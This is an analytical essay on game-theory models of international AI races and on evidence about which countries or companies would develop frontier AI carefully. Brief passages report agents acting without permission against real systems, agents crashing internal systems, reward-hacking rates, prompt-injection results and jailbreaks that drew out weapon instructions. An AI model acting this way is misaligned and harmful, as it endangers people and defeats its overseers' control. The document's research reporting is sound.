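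Jensen and colleagues' best-known result is about developers who differ in caution. In the main version, the careful developer is the one that believes safety is hard to achieve. It correctly believes that *A* is 10, while its rival thinks *A* is higher and so underestimates the danger. If the rival is wildly overconfident, subsidising the careful developer is safer than giving the rival the same subsidy. If the rival is only somewhat overconfident, subsidising the rival can be safer. They conclude that helping a much more careful developer often improves safety, while helping a slightly more careful one can often be harmful.

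The detailed results support a narrower version of this conclusion. The test for a much more careful developer compares subsidising that developer with subsidising another, so it doesn't show that subsidising the careful one is better than leaving the race alone. The test also works only if only the winner can cause a disaster. If losing developers can cause one too, even a very large difference in caution doesn't guarantee that the careful developer is the better recipient.

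The result also depends on what caution means. When Jensen and colleagues define the careful developer as the one that expects more harm from a disaster, they find many cases in which subsidising its less careful rival is safer. If the careful developer gets the subsidy, its rival cuts corners to keep up, and the careful one may be unable to offset the extra danger. Subsidising the rival instead gives it less need to cut corners, and the careful developer doesn't sacrifice much safety to stay competitive.

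This is a poor argument for sending chips to a reckless government. The model covers a single contest and leaves out anything the recipient might do with its chips afterwards. Jensen and colleagues checked their claims by solving the game at many combinations of parameters, and they describe the results as robust observations, not proofs. The work does undermine the idea that any recipient slightly more responsible than its rival is worth backing, because the rival's response may outweigh a modest difference in caution.

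### When a close race is safer than an uneven one

In the first model, a tie is the most dangerous position. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), a preliminary draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, reaches a more complicated result by giving states the option to wait.

In this model, two states develop a risky technology, and each has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3. In every period, each state has some chance of moving up a level. A state can wait or deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build. At level 2, it can also deploy a weaker version, which it understands better and which is less likely to cause a disaster. At level 3, the technology is completely safe. The winner gets 0 and the loser gets −*e*, but if there is a disaster, both get −1. Since *e* is less than 1, losing is always better than a disaster.

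A state at level 1 can deploy only the riskiest version of its AI. If it catches up to level 2, it can deploy an equally powerful version with less risk. Catching up therefore makes a laggard safer if it was desperate enough to gamble. It makes a laggard more dangerous if it would otherwise have waited, because it now has a reasonable chance of winning and both states have a reason to deploy. Stafford and colleagues compare the states to runners in a race. Runners who are level can hope to win honestly and those far behind give up, but those slightly too far behind to win honestly may cut across the course.

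Whether an uneven race is more dangerous than a tie depends on enmity multiplied by the strength of the laggard's basic technology. The uneven race is more dangerous when this product is high, and the tie is more dangerous when it is in a middle range. When the product is very low, both states wait until the technology is safe, so there is no risk. This pattern holds under stated limits on the other parameters, and a similar one appeared in numerical tests over a wide range of values.

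Stafford and colleagues apply this to middle powers watching two great powers compete. If a hostile and capable laggard is about to gamble, outsiders might make the world safer by helping it catch up, or by helping the leader get so far ahead that the laggard gives up. They warn against treating this as general advice and suggest that reducing enmity may work better. In their model, higher enmity never lowers the risk, while the effect of changing the gap depends on the other factors.

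In a race among three states, a single leader is safest when enmity is low or the laggards' technology is weak, and a three-way tie is safest when enmity is high and the laggards' technology is strong. Between these extremes, two leaders and one laggard can be safer than either. Helping an ally catch up with the leader might therefore make the race safer or more dangerous, depending on how the remaining laggard sees its prospects.

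The same model gives an example of risk compensation, which means taking more risks because a safeguard has made each one smaller. When enmity is 0.3, the states' behaviour in the safest equilibrium depends on how likely the most powerful version of the technology is to cause a disaster if used before it is fully safe. If the chance is above about 20 per cent, neither state uses it. If the chance is between 17 and 20 per cent, they use it only when they are tied. Below 17 per cent, they always use it. An advance that cut the danger of each use from 21 to 16 per cent would therefore make a disaster more likely overall, and it would take further progress to reverse that increase. When enmity is high, states are already willing to take the risk, so safety advances are more likely to help.

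Frustrated laggards look especially dangerous because of the assumption that a laggard's chance of winning with a given deployment doesn't shrink as the leader moves further ahead. If the race instead ends once one side is far enough in front, Stafford and colleagues expect both sides to cut the most corners just before that point.

### Does it help to know how far a rival has got?

Helpers often offer information, such as intelligence on a rival's programme or tests of its models. Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that such knowledge increases the danger, because a leader that can see a rival close behind has a reason to cut corners. For two teams with enmity at 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2, their formulas give no risk if neither team knows any capability, including its own. The risk is 33 per cent if each team knows only its own capability and 42 per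 cent if both teams know both.

In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (2023), Emery-Xu, Park and Trager show that whether helping one country makes a race safer or more dangerous depends on how decisive the race is. Decisiveness, *m*, measures how reliably a lead in performance brings victory. When *m* is 6, a state with a performance lead of 0.1 wins about 65 per cent of the time, and one with a lead of 0.5 wins about 95 per cent. In the limit as *m* goes to infinity, the better performer always wins, and the model becomes the one by Armstrong and colleagues.

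When states learn each other's capabilities, they may find that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and sacrifice safety to win. In the main example, where enmity is 0.9, the first effect is stronger when *m* is below 6 and the second is stronger when it is above 6. Openness about progress is therefore safer when the race is uncertain (low *m*), and secrecy is safer when a small advantage would decide it (high *m*).

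Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with cases from the Cold War. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of intercontinental missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961 American officials had learned that the Soviet Union had 4 and the United States had 40. Knowing the truth earlier might have prevented much of the rush. In the second case, better information sped up the race. President Eisenhower had given the American satellite programme low priority, but he sped it up after the Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 showed him how close the race was. The first American satellite followed four months later. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their argument, so the cases don't test it.

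Decisiveness can also change during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the range had narrowed, and the American government was spending heavily and in secret. If AI follows the same course, openness that calms rivals early in the race could alarm them later.

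Published tests of a rival's models, such as the British and American assessment of Kimi K3, are information of this kind. They would calm officials who had overestimated China's progress and worry those who had assumed it was far behind.

Two further results make it harder to choose which country to help. When the loser's tests can also cause a disaster, the overall risk rises, partly because each state benefits less from its own care. And a state that minds disasters more than its rival does will still lower its safety standards in response to that rival. Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that democracies mind disasters more, and in their model a democracy is less careful when it races an autocracy than when it races another democracy. A helper who chooses a country for its record outside a race could overestimate how careful that country will be in one.

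### Can rivals slow down together?

The models so far mostly describe how players behave once a race has begun. Several papers from 2026 examine when players would hold back, which gives helpers more to consider than whether to help the leader or the laggard.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies that compete for commercial leadership and share the danger of a catastrophe. When they race, they put half their compute into making AI more capable. They take 18 months to get from AI that automates software engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximised their joint profits, this would take 69 months, with a 6 per cent chance of catastrophe. The companies would nearly halt capability research, giving it only 0.06 per cent of their compute.

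The 75 per cent is an assumption taken from a published scenario, not something Gan discovered. If the starting figure is 25 per cent, the common rule lowers it to about 4. The comparisons between policies are more useful:

| Change to the three-company race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| No change | 75% |
| Two companies compete | 53% |
| Four companies compete | 81% |
| Arriving early matters half as much for the prize | 49% |
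| Every company raises safety research from 5 to 25 per cent of compute | 54% |
| One company adopts the near-halt alone | 57% |

When one company holds back, the others reduce their research only from 50 to 35 per cent of compute, so its restraint achieves 27 per cent of what the common rule would. The extra safety research also helps less than it could, because the companies respond by racing harder. If states behave the same way, help that makes one country more careful will do some good, but much less than an arrangement that also covers its rivals.

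In Gan's model, companies would also slow down if each published every advance immediately, since nobody could get ahead. In practice, publication takes time, and the findings would also reach foreign competitors, which the model leaves out. Still, the result suggests that giving a discovery to all competitors at the same time has a very different effect from giving it to one.

Fudenberg and Koh ask in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) whether two firms could restrain themselves without outside rules. In their model, each firm can change its speed at any time, while safety knowledge improves at a steady rate. Danger appears only when the more advanced firm gets ahead of what safety knowledge can handle. The firms race when the danger is low, pace themselves when it is high, and may do either in between, depending on what each expects of the other.

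Suppose safety knowledge advances at a fraction *g* of the firms' top speed, and profits grow at a rate *k* when both firms race. If the firms start level with each other and with safety knowledge, both do better by keeping pace with safety knowledge when the hazard from racing exceeds (1 − *g*)*k*. For example, if racing would raise profits by 20 per cent a year and safety knowledge advances at half the top speed, the threshold is a hazard of 10 per cent a year. Faster safety research lowers the threshold, which is a reason to fund it that doesn't depend on favouring one competitor.

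When the firms pace themselves, the one behind always races until it catches up, while the leader goes a chosen distance and then pauses. The follower adds no danger while it is behind, because only the most advanced system creates any. Helping the follower can therefore be harmless in this model, provided the leader stays paused. Hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain, since a firm that secretly resumes can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Information can only alarm or reassure players in a single all-or-nothing race, but when they can respond to each other over time, it also lets them catch cheating early. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to the United States and China, but they designed the model for firms that maximise profits.

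*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, uses a game between two states to examine when a moratorium on superintelligence would serve a government's own interests. Each state either races or pauses. If a state races and wins, there is a 15 per cent chance of disaster, an estimate based on surveys of AI researchers. The other important number is *C*, the harm from losing control of AI relative to the value of winning safely.

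The appendix gives formulas for when each state would pause. The results below are for bitter rivals who are fairly sure that superintelligence is possible. With the lead shown in the table, the stronger state has an 88 per cent chance of winning if both states make the same choice.

| Cost *C* | Rivals are level | One state has a clear lead |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Both pause or both race, depending on trust | The leader pauses and the laggard races |
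| 5 | Both pause or both race, depending on trust | Both pause |

Helping one of two equal rivals get ahead can thus rule out either a joint race or a joint pause. When *C* is 5, the lead makes the leader willing to pause whatever the laggard does, and the laggard then prefers to pause too. When *C* is 2, the laggard takes advantage of the leader's caution and races. The chance of disaster is then about 6 per cent, compared with 15 per cent if both had raced and zero if both had paused. The help lowers the risk only if the rivals would not have trusted each other enough to pause without it.

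Reducing the benefit of winning has a more reliable effect. If losing safely still brings 30 per cent of the benefit of winning, the value of *C* at which equal rivals could agree to pause falls from about 1.6 to 0.8. Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma also appears in this model, but only over part of the range.

Even a pause that both sides want may not last. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines a verified pause between two countries whose stocks of compute keep growing. A country that secretly resumed development would need less and less time to reach the level at which the frontier was paused, and the problem gets worse faster when the countries are more alike. Helping the country that is behind catch up could therefore make an agreement more fragile. Cheaper monitoring and quicker responses to cheating can extend the pause, so a third country could contribute inspectors or monitoring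 equipment without changing who is ahead.

### From models to real states

The most consistent finding in these models is that rivals take fewer risks when they have less to lose from coming second. Armstrong, Stafford, Emery-Xu, Roussel and their colleagues all find this, although their results differ on the effect of a lead. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that enmity can be high because two states are old enemies or because the technology would leave the loser badly exposed. Governments can't quickly end an old rivalry, but they may be able to promise a competitor a share of the benefits or a guarantee of its security. The models assume that the competitor believes the promise.

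None of them can turn news about the actual race into a probability of disaster. The formula 1 − *D*/*e* measures the lead in the same units as precautions, so a lead in months can't be converted into a risk until someone estimates how many months full precautions would take. If they would delay the leader by a year and enmity is 1, a three-month lead implies a 75 per cent risk and an eight-month lead a 33 per cent risk. Recent estimates of China's lag cover that whole range, and nobody knows whether full precautions would take a year.

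The players are also simpler than governments. Each has a single set of goals and responds to its rival in the way that best serves those goals. Roussel and colleagues note that American leaders face a presidential election every four years and may put staying in power ahead of the country's long-term interest. Private companies do most of the AI development in both countries, so a government that wanted to slow down would first have to make them comply.

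Most of the models have only two players, so they omit the countries outside the leading pair, which receive most offers of help. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), another model of a race between two equals, lists smaller states and private actors among the things it leaves out. The three-state version by Stafford and colleagues is an exception, but all three states are competing for the same prize. It doesn't represent a country that wants AI for its hospitals or makes chips for one of the leaders.

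Nearly all these models assume the race is already under way, which is their most serious gap for anyone worried about provoking a national project. Jensen and colleagues do not let developers enter or leave the competition, and Emery-Xu and colleagues take each state's entry and budget as given. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is yet racing towards superintelligence. If they are right, the greatest danger of helping China's rivals is that China would start racing, and the formula for a race between committed competitors gives no probability for that. The main exception is a separate line of work on whether a leader can persuade a laggard to drop out by sharing technology.

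## Can a helper tell which countries would be careful?

A helper who wants a careful country to lead must first find one that is considerably more careful than its rivals. Jensen and colleagues found that subsidising a developer only slightly more careful than its rival can often do harm. There is no accepted ranking of countries by how carefully they would build frontier AI, so a helper would have to piece one together from laws, testing bodies, companies' safety practices, public opinion and governments' records with other dangers. Nearly all of this evidence comes from ordinary times, but the helper needs to know what a government would do once it believed that cutting corners would let it win.

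### Binding law and its enforcement

Outside the United States and China, binding law on the most capable models is rare. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) examined the laws, official guidance and strategies of nineteen jurisdictions and the European Union as they stood on 30 July 2026. They looked for provisions in four areas: duties to assess large-scale risks, ways to test models or check claims about them, bans and ways to detect breaches, and duties to report serious incidents. Sixteen of the twenty had provisions in at least three. But only 22 per cent of the provisions were in binding law, and no jurisdiction outside the EU legally required a model's developer to evaluate it.

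Counting provisions would make many governments look more careful than they are. Eleven jurisdictions cover all four areas, but only five have more than one provision in each. Their bans target what someone does with an AI system nearly four times as often as what the system can do, so authorities mostly have to wait for harm before they can act. Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the sample's most demanding duties on AI providers, but a helper can't tell from a draft law whether their governments are unusually cautious or are willing to be strict because foreign companies would bear most of the cost.

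Schwab and colleagues left out defence and national security because governments often exempt these fields from their AI laws and publish little about them. The EU's AI Act, for example, does not apply to systems made exclusively for military use. A national project run with little caution would probably fall under such an exemption, so a helper could learn little about it from even a perfect score for civilian law.

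Enforcement is harder to compare than law. The mapping records what the rules require but not how often anyone enforces them. It cites Anton Leicht, a critic of middle powers' attempts to regulate frontier developers. He argues that the EU has repeatedly delayed implementing its AI Act and would struggle politically to enforce it against those developers.

The two leading powers don't fit on a simple scale of strictness either. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports the research firm SemiAnalysis's view that China's binding rules mainly cover applications and their effects on users, and don't require developers to assess risks according to what a model can do. In the United States, California, New York and Illinois have laws on frontier AI, while the federal government largely leaves companies to regulate themselves. Yet the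 Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) recounts that in June 2026 the Commerce Department, citing national security, used export-control powers to order the suspension of Claude Fable 5 within days of its release. A government with few AI laws can evidently act fast when it chooses to, but its future officials would have no obligation to do so.

### Institutes that test models

A government can't respond to dangers it can't detect, so the ability to test models is a better sign of caution than a strategy document. Britain has that ability, and in July 2026 its AI Security Institute reported that agents had acted without permission against real systems and people nineteen times in ten test runs. But almost every evaluation body that Schwab and colleagues mapped lacks the authority to act on its results. A well-staffed institute therefore suggests that a government wants to know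 about the risks, but it is much weaker evidence that the government would delay a model.

China has a looser arrangement. In February 2025 it launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes as the country's self-declared counterpart to other countries' safety institutes. According to ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Safety Money Problem*, the association is a network of people who already work at universities and state-backed institutions, and it started without its own staff or budget. ChinaTalk considers a working group on AI safety standards more influential. That group's chair, Zhou Bowen, also runs Shanghai AI Lab. The lab has a safety programme and produces about a tenth of the papers in one database of Chinese frontier-safety research, but it also trains its own models. At the working group's first meeting, on 31 March, Zhou called for "anticipating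 frontier risks in advance", according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*.

ChinaTalk estimates that Western donors give $250 million to $600 million a year for AI safety, but finds almost no funding for independent groups in China. Chinese law puts charities under the leadership of the Communist Party and requires foreign non-profits to register an office or work through an approved partner. A difference between the two countries in the number of independent safety groups would therefore partly reflect their charity laws.

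Official Chinese statements about the risks have been mixed. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reported that one state-affiliated think tank accepted that people might lose control of very advanced AI, but ranked this a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely to happen soon. By September 2026, China's AI regulator was also warning about loss of control, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. In Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, Kendra Schaefer of the consulting firm Trivium argues that China takes AI risk seriously but refuses to accept that its own progress is the problem.

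The word "safety" can also mislead foreign readers. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns that the Party's political goals remain central to its plans for AI, and that parts of the official idea of safety are unsafe by the standards of freer societies. A helper who gave a government credit for every rule with "safety" in its title would reward some censorship.

### What companies publish and how their models behave

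The evidence about companies is more detailed, and it shows that nationality is a poor guide to caution. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit working to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published its latest grades for nine companies in July 2026. Seven outside experts reviewed evidence on 37 indicators, gathered up to 3 June, and graded the companies in six areas. One area, existential safety, covers plans for controlling AI that could match or exceed human abilities.

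| Company | Parent company's country | Overall score (maximum 4.3) | Overall grade | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | 2.66 | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | United States | 2.28 | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | United States | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | United States | 1.32 | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | D- | F |
| xAI | United States | 0.65 | F | F |
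| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 | F | F |

The American companies average 1.78 and the Chinese companies 0.74, but the American scores range from 0.65 to 2.66, a spread about twice as wide as the gap between the two averages. Someone who helped American AI in general might strengthen xAI, which scored lower than two of the three Chinese companies. No company scored above a D+ in the area that matters most for a race to superintelligence.

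Strict law doesn't guarantee careful companies. The EU is a leader in regulating AI safety, but Mistral, its top developer, came last. Law may still have some effect. The institute attributes the ratings of Z.ai and Alibaba largely to Chinese regulation, since neither company has published a safety framework of its own.

The scores depend heavily on what companies disclose. The Future of Life Institute has to assume that the companies' official reports are truthful, and it can't see important practices such as how well they protect their models from theft. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not answer its survey. The index also leaves out Moonshot, which had the best Chinese model in late November.

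SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies had released between 2021 and mid-September 2026, and found published safety results for 31 of them. Only nine models had results available by launch. The companies may have run other tests in private, and SemiAnalysis gave no equivalent figure for American developers, so its count doesn't show which country is more careful. It also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public test results covering cyber, biological and loss-of-control dangers. That is more worrying than the low percentage, because frontier models are the most likely to be dangerous.

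A lack of reported accidents is just as hard to interpret. Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* explains that China requires serious cybersecurity incidents to be reported to the authorities, but neither China nor the American federal government generally requires companies to tell the public about them. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed theirs in 2026 anyway. Chinese technical papers describe agents that exploited network access and sometimes crashed internal systems, but none describes an agent attacking an outsider. Chinese developers may have had fewer accidents, or may not have disclosed them. If a helper compared countries by counting reported incidents, the more open country would look more dangerous.

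Independent tests of the models avoid some of these problems. The safety start-up Gray Swan released a set in December 2026, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. One test measured reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this 0.8 per cent of the time and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8 per cent. Open-weight models from Z.ai and Moonshot did badly, but so did one from the American chipmaker Nvidia. In another test, attackers hid malicious instructions in material the model had to read. Two of Google's Gemini 4 models resisted best, while the attacks succeeded against an Nvidia model 94.3 per cent of the time. Because a company can have one of the safest models on one test and one of the least safe on another, it is hard to rate a single company, and harder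 to rate a country.

Earlier tests gave clearer evidence against China. China Media Project's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* describes how researchers took about five minutes to get instructions for making weapons and drugs from DeepSeek and Alibaba models. They used a trick that OpenAI had blocked long before, although OpenAI worked under far less regulation. Those models are now old. In May 2026 Concordia AI, which runs its own tests, reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but that safety against loss of control had stagnated.

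### Public opinion and past hazards

Public opinion is even weaker evidence. ChinaTalk argues that a lack of money holds back Chinese safety work more than a lack of concern does, though it describes a common claim that Chinese people are optimistic about technology and so worry less about AI. A worried public can restrain leaders only if they answer to it and it knows about the project. It might also demand speed after a frightening foreign breakthrough.

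Past emergencies show how governments behave under stress, but there are few of them and they can be interpreted in more than one way. Trivium China Podcast takes China's handling of COVID-19 as a sign that Beijing would close itself off after a major AI incident and not share what had happened. Other countries would then lose a warning, but China wouldn't necessarily be careless, because a secretive government can still be very strict at home.

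The American record is also hard to interpret. The government kept working on the atomic bomb after the German threat had ended. More recently, the Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's model, and Anthropic gave up the contract over concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. In that case the company was more careful than the state. A helper who believes in American caution has to decide whether the company or the state would be in charge of a national project. With so few cases, a helper can also easily pick the ones that favour a country they already like.

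### Caution that has not been tempted

The best evidence of how caution holds up under competition comes from the companies, and it is discouraging. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, the four highest-scoring companies, have all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models came close to agreed danger limits. The Future of Life Institute notes that some of them now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that this voluntary system is eroding before governments have put anything durable in its place. The retreat doesn't prove that these four are less careful than the rest, since companies that made no promise had none to break. But it does show that a promise made early in a race can be a poor guide to later conduct.

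Most middle powers haven't reached even that stage. None of them has had to choose between delaying a frontier model and losing first place, so a clean record may only reflect a lack of opportunity to be reckless. France comes closest because Mistral trains general-purpose models, but Schwab and colleagues estimate that these fall below the frontier threshold of 10²⁶ training operations. Mistral's leaders often play down the risks of frontier AI, and the company's score was the lowest in the index. One company isn't enough to judge a country by, but it should make a helper hesitate to assume that countries outside the race would be more careful if they joined.

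Help that gives such a country enough chips to compete makes its past record a less reliable guide to how careful it would be. A careless rival may have the same effect, as in the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues.

Governments also change. China Media Project observed that in 2025 the Trump administration was dismantling what little AI regulation the United States had. A helper that had chosen the country for its earlier policy would already have been supporting a different policy. Such a change matters less if the helper can stop the help, as with access to a model. Data centres and trained engineers stay in place when a new government takes over, so a helper providing them has to judge the next government too.

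### Judging and refusing to judge

The evidence on laws, institutes and companies supports Karnofsky's warning that people are too sure which countries are the good ones. A helper would have some basis for ranking the United States first on its best companies' safety practices, the EU first on binding law, or China first on how much regulation its developers face. In the same Cold Takes essay, Karnofsky asked which governments are least likely to use advanced technology to entrench one group's power, and could not name any that inspired real confidence.

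Some judges also have ties to AI companies. Karnofsky, one of the best-known sceptics about picking winners, has since joined Anthropic, the company at the top of the scorecard, according to 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. That doesn't make the argument wrong, but a helper would benefit from asking people outside the favoured country whether they see the same difference in caution.

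One could reply that nobody can avoid taking sides. A chipmaker that sells to everyone helps whoever can afford the most chips, and a donor who stays out leaves the current leader ahead. Even a general appeal for caution can favour the developers who ignore it. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Karnofsky argued that many of those involved want to race and aren't simply forced into it by their rivals. If so, many of them would ignore such an appeal.

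This reply shows that refusing to judge has consequences, but not that a helper's judgement is good enough to act on. Openly trying to shift the odds of which country leads may also alarm a rival that would otherwise have stayed calm. A helper who can't tell which country is more careful has a good reason to prefer help that works whichever country leads.

### Attempts to work it out

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, tried to replace intuition with explicit estimates. *Detailed discussion of important, actionable questions for the most important century*, an appendix to Karnofsky's 2022 essay, describes a spreadsheet that a team under Tom Davidson and Joe Carlsmith produced. The team began with the odds that each country would gain a decisive lead in AI. It then estimated how much different interventions would change those odds, and how likely various outcomes would be if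 a given country led. Karnofsky thought that immigration policy, subsidies for chip factories and export controls, among other things, could shift the odds.

Karnofsky seriously doubted the result. The model was hard to follow and probably brittle, so small changes in how the team built it might change the answer a lot. Karnofsky thought critics would be right to mock it if Open Philanthropy used it in that form for high-stakes decisions. The team was instead trying many combinations of assumptions, to find conclusions that held up under most of them and assumptions that deserved more research. This is a sensible use for such a model, but a donor would need much more to decide which country to help.

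The spreadsheet also needed a judgement about values, so two donors could agree on every probability in it and still back different countries. They would have to decide how much worse it would be for AI to escape human control than for one group to rule permanently, and where a safe but mediocre future falls between them. Karnofsky thought too many people treated a single outcome as all that mattered.

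Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grants on AI governance, had faced the same problem when deciding what to fund. The grant-makers were looking for intermediate goals, which are more specific than "reduce the risk from AI" but broader than a single project. Making one country more likely to lead in AI is one such goal. By 2021 Muehlhauser had spent hundreds of hours discussing these goals with experienced people in the field, and found very little agreement on which would do more good than harm. They also disagreed about more basic questions, including whether faster or slower AI progress would be safer. Muehlhauser suspected there was even less agreement than a few years earlier, perhaps because more people had joined the field. This uncertainty was one reason the programme struggled to find grants worth making.

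In late 2022, the think tank Rethink Priorities ran its *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, which Open Philanthropy commissioned. It wrote to 229 people it believed to be knowledgeable and received 107 replies. The survey asked how they would feel about donors funding each of 53 possible goals, what overall plan they thought could get humanity safely through the development of advanced AI, and how likely they thought an existential catastrophe was. Rethink Priorities put the summary of results in an online folder and asked readers to follow a policy on sharing them. The survey is good evidence that specialists considered the choice of goals unsettled in 2022, but its public announcement gives no scores for any of the goals, so the announcement can't be used to argue for or against backing a particular country.

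### A break-even calculation

A calculation with invented numbers, much simpler than Open Philanthropy's, shows what a helper would need to know. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent if the careful country leads and 20 per cent otherwise. Help that raises that country's chance of leading by 5 percentage points then lowers the risk by 0.05 × 10, or 0.5 percentage points.

Now suppose the same help makes a crash project 5 points more likely, whether in the recipient or in a rival, and that such a project would add 15 points of risk. This raises the risk by 0.05 × 15, or 0.75 points. Overall, the help makes a catastrophe 0.25 points more likely, even though the helper chose the right country.

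| Input | Starting value | Value at which the help breaks even | Overall change in risk if the input doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in the careful country's chance of leading | 5 points | 7.5 points | Falls by 0.25 points |
| Difference in risk between the possible leaders | 10 points | 15 points | Falls by 0.25 points |
| Rise in the chance of a crash project | 5 points | 3.3 points | Rises by 1 point |
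| Risk that a crash project adds | 15 points | 10 points | Rises by 1 point |

With these risks, the help has to add at least 1.5 points to the careful country's chance of leading for every point it adds to the chance of a crash project. Doubling the programme wouldn't improve matters if it doubled both increases. Less provocative help could, as could a bigger difference in caution between countries. But if competition raised the careful country's own risk from 10 to 15 per cent, the benefit would shrink from 0.5 to 0.25 points.

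The answer also changes if the helper cares who holds power afterwards. Let a safe success by the careful country be worth 1, a safe success by its rival 0.9 and a catastrophe 0. The careful country has a 90 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe, so its lead is worth 0.9 × 1, or 0.9. Its rival's lead is worth 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72. Shifting 5 percentage points of the chance of leading from the rival to the careful country is then worth 0.05 × 0.18, which is as good as removing 0.9 points of risk. The crash project still does no more than 0.75 points of harm, so the help now looks worthwhile. If the helper instead valued the rival's success at 1.1, the benefit would drop to 0.1 points. A 10 per cent difference in how the helper rates the two governments can therefore decide whether the help looks worthwhile.

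A crash project could also leave a small group in control. If that made a safe success worth 0.1 less, it would subtract roughly another 0.35 points, enough to make the help harmful again even for a helper who preferred the careful country's government.

So far we have assumed that the helper knows which country is careful. Suppose instead that the helper is right with probability *c*, and that a mistake does as much harm as a correct choice does good. Leaving aside who holds power afterwards, the expected benefit is 0.5 × (2*c* − 1) points. A helper who is 75 per cent sure can expect only half the original benefit, and one who is guessing can expect none. Even if the help raised the chance of a crash project by only 2 points, adding 0.3 points of risk, the helper would have to be at least 80 per cent sure that it had picked the more careful country to break even.

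## Does widening the leading country's advantage buy time for safety?

Some people who worry about safety want to help the United States and its allies widen their lead over China, so that American developers can slow down when their models become most dangerous. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that if Chinese developers catch up, American companies will feel pressure to release models without careful testing, and governments will hesitate to regulate them. Anthropic, which would profit from weaker Chinese competition, believes that stricter controls on chips and on distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028.

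For the argument to hold, the help must widen the lead, the lead must last until the dangerous stage, American developers must use it for safety work, and China must not respond with a crash programme. A helper who thought each of these four steps 70 per cent likely, given the ones before it, should put the chance of all four at only 24 per cent. If the lead fades, the help will have achieved little, but if American developers use the lead to go faster, or China starts a crash programme, the help may have made matters worse.

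### Ways to widen the lead

The Institute for Progress' *Preparing for Automated AI R&D*, a think tank's report from August 2026, makes 23 recommendations to the American government and AI companies. Seven of them would extend the lead over China:

- Congress and the Commerce Department would tighten controls on chipmaking equipment and close gaps in the controls on chips.
- Several agencies would help companies stop foreign developers from distilling their models, and the Commerce Department would keep track of who buys American chips.
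- Defence and intelligence agencies would agree on how to protect model weights from theft and try out the methods in a government facility.
- Congress would make sure that developers have enough electricity and can build data centres in the United States.

Electricity and building permits give American developers more compute, but nothing obliges them to spend it on safety. A new power station would help xAI as much as it would help Anthropic, despite their very different safety grades. These measures probably also speed up frontier AI development, so the dangerous stage may arrive sooner, leaving the United States with a longer lead but less time to prepare.

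The institute's list leaves out skilled immigration, which Karnofsky thought could change which country is likely to lead. An engineer who moves from China to the United States strengthens the American side and weakens the Chinese one. The United States already keeps most of the Chinese researchers it attracts, so it would gain more by admitting new people than by persuading those already there to stay. A government could also give priority to people who work on alignment or security, which would improve safety even if the lead didn't grow.

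Protecting models from theft is easier to justify, because a single stolen copy could wipe out a long lead. Security doesn't make anyone's models more capable, and a rival would struggle to object publicly to losing the chance to steal. But good security takes time and money. Anthropic now trains sensitive models on isolated computing clusters and has fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

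Companies under commercial pressure may also lower their security standards. Greenblatt complained in *ryan_greenblatt's shortform* (2025) that Anthropic had weakened a security requirement about a week before announcing that the relevant protections were in place. The requirement no longer covered theft by employees with access to systems that process model weights. Anthropic called the change minor, but Greenblatt pointed out that outsiders couldn't tell how many employees had such access. This is one reason to want a shared standard that companies can't revise by themselves.

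Export controls act most directly on a rival, since they limit the compute it can buy. In 2025 Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* reported that the controls made it harder for Chinese companies to run models for customers, more than to train them. Moonshot's Kimi K2 was very slow after its launch, and the company acknowledged the complaints. Releasing the weights let foreign hosting services with better chips run the model instead. By causing chip shortages, the controls may therefore have encouraged Chinese companies to publish capable models, and anyone who downloads such a model can remove its safeguards.

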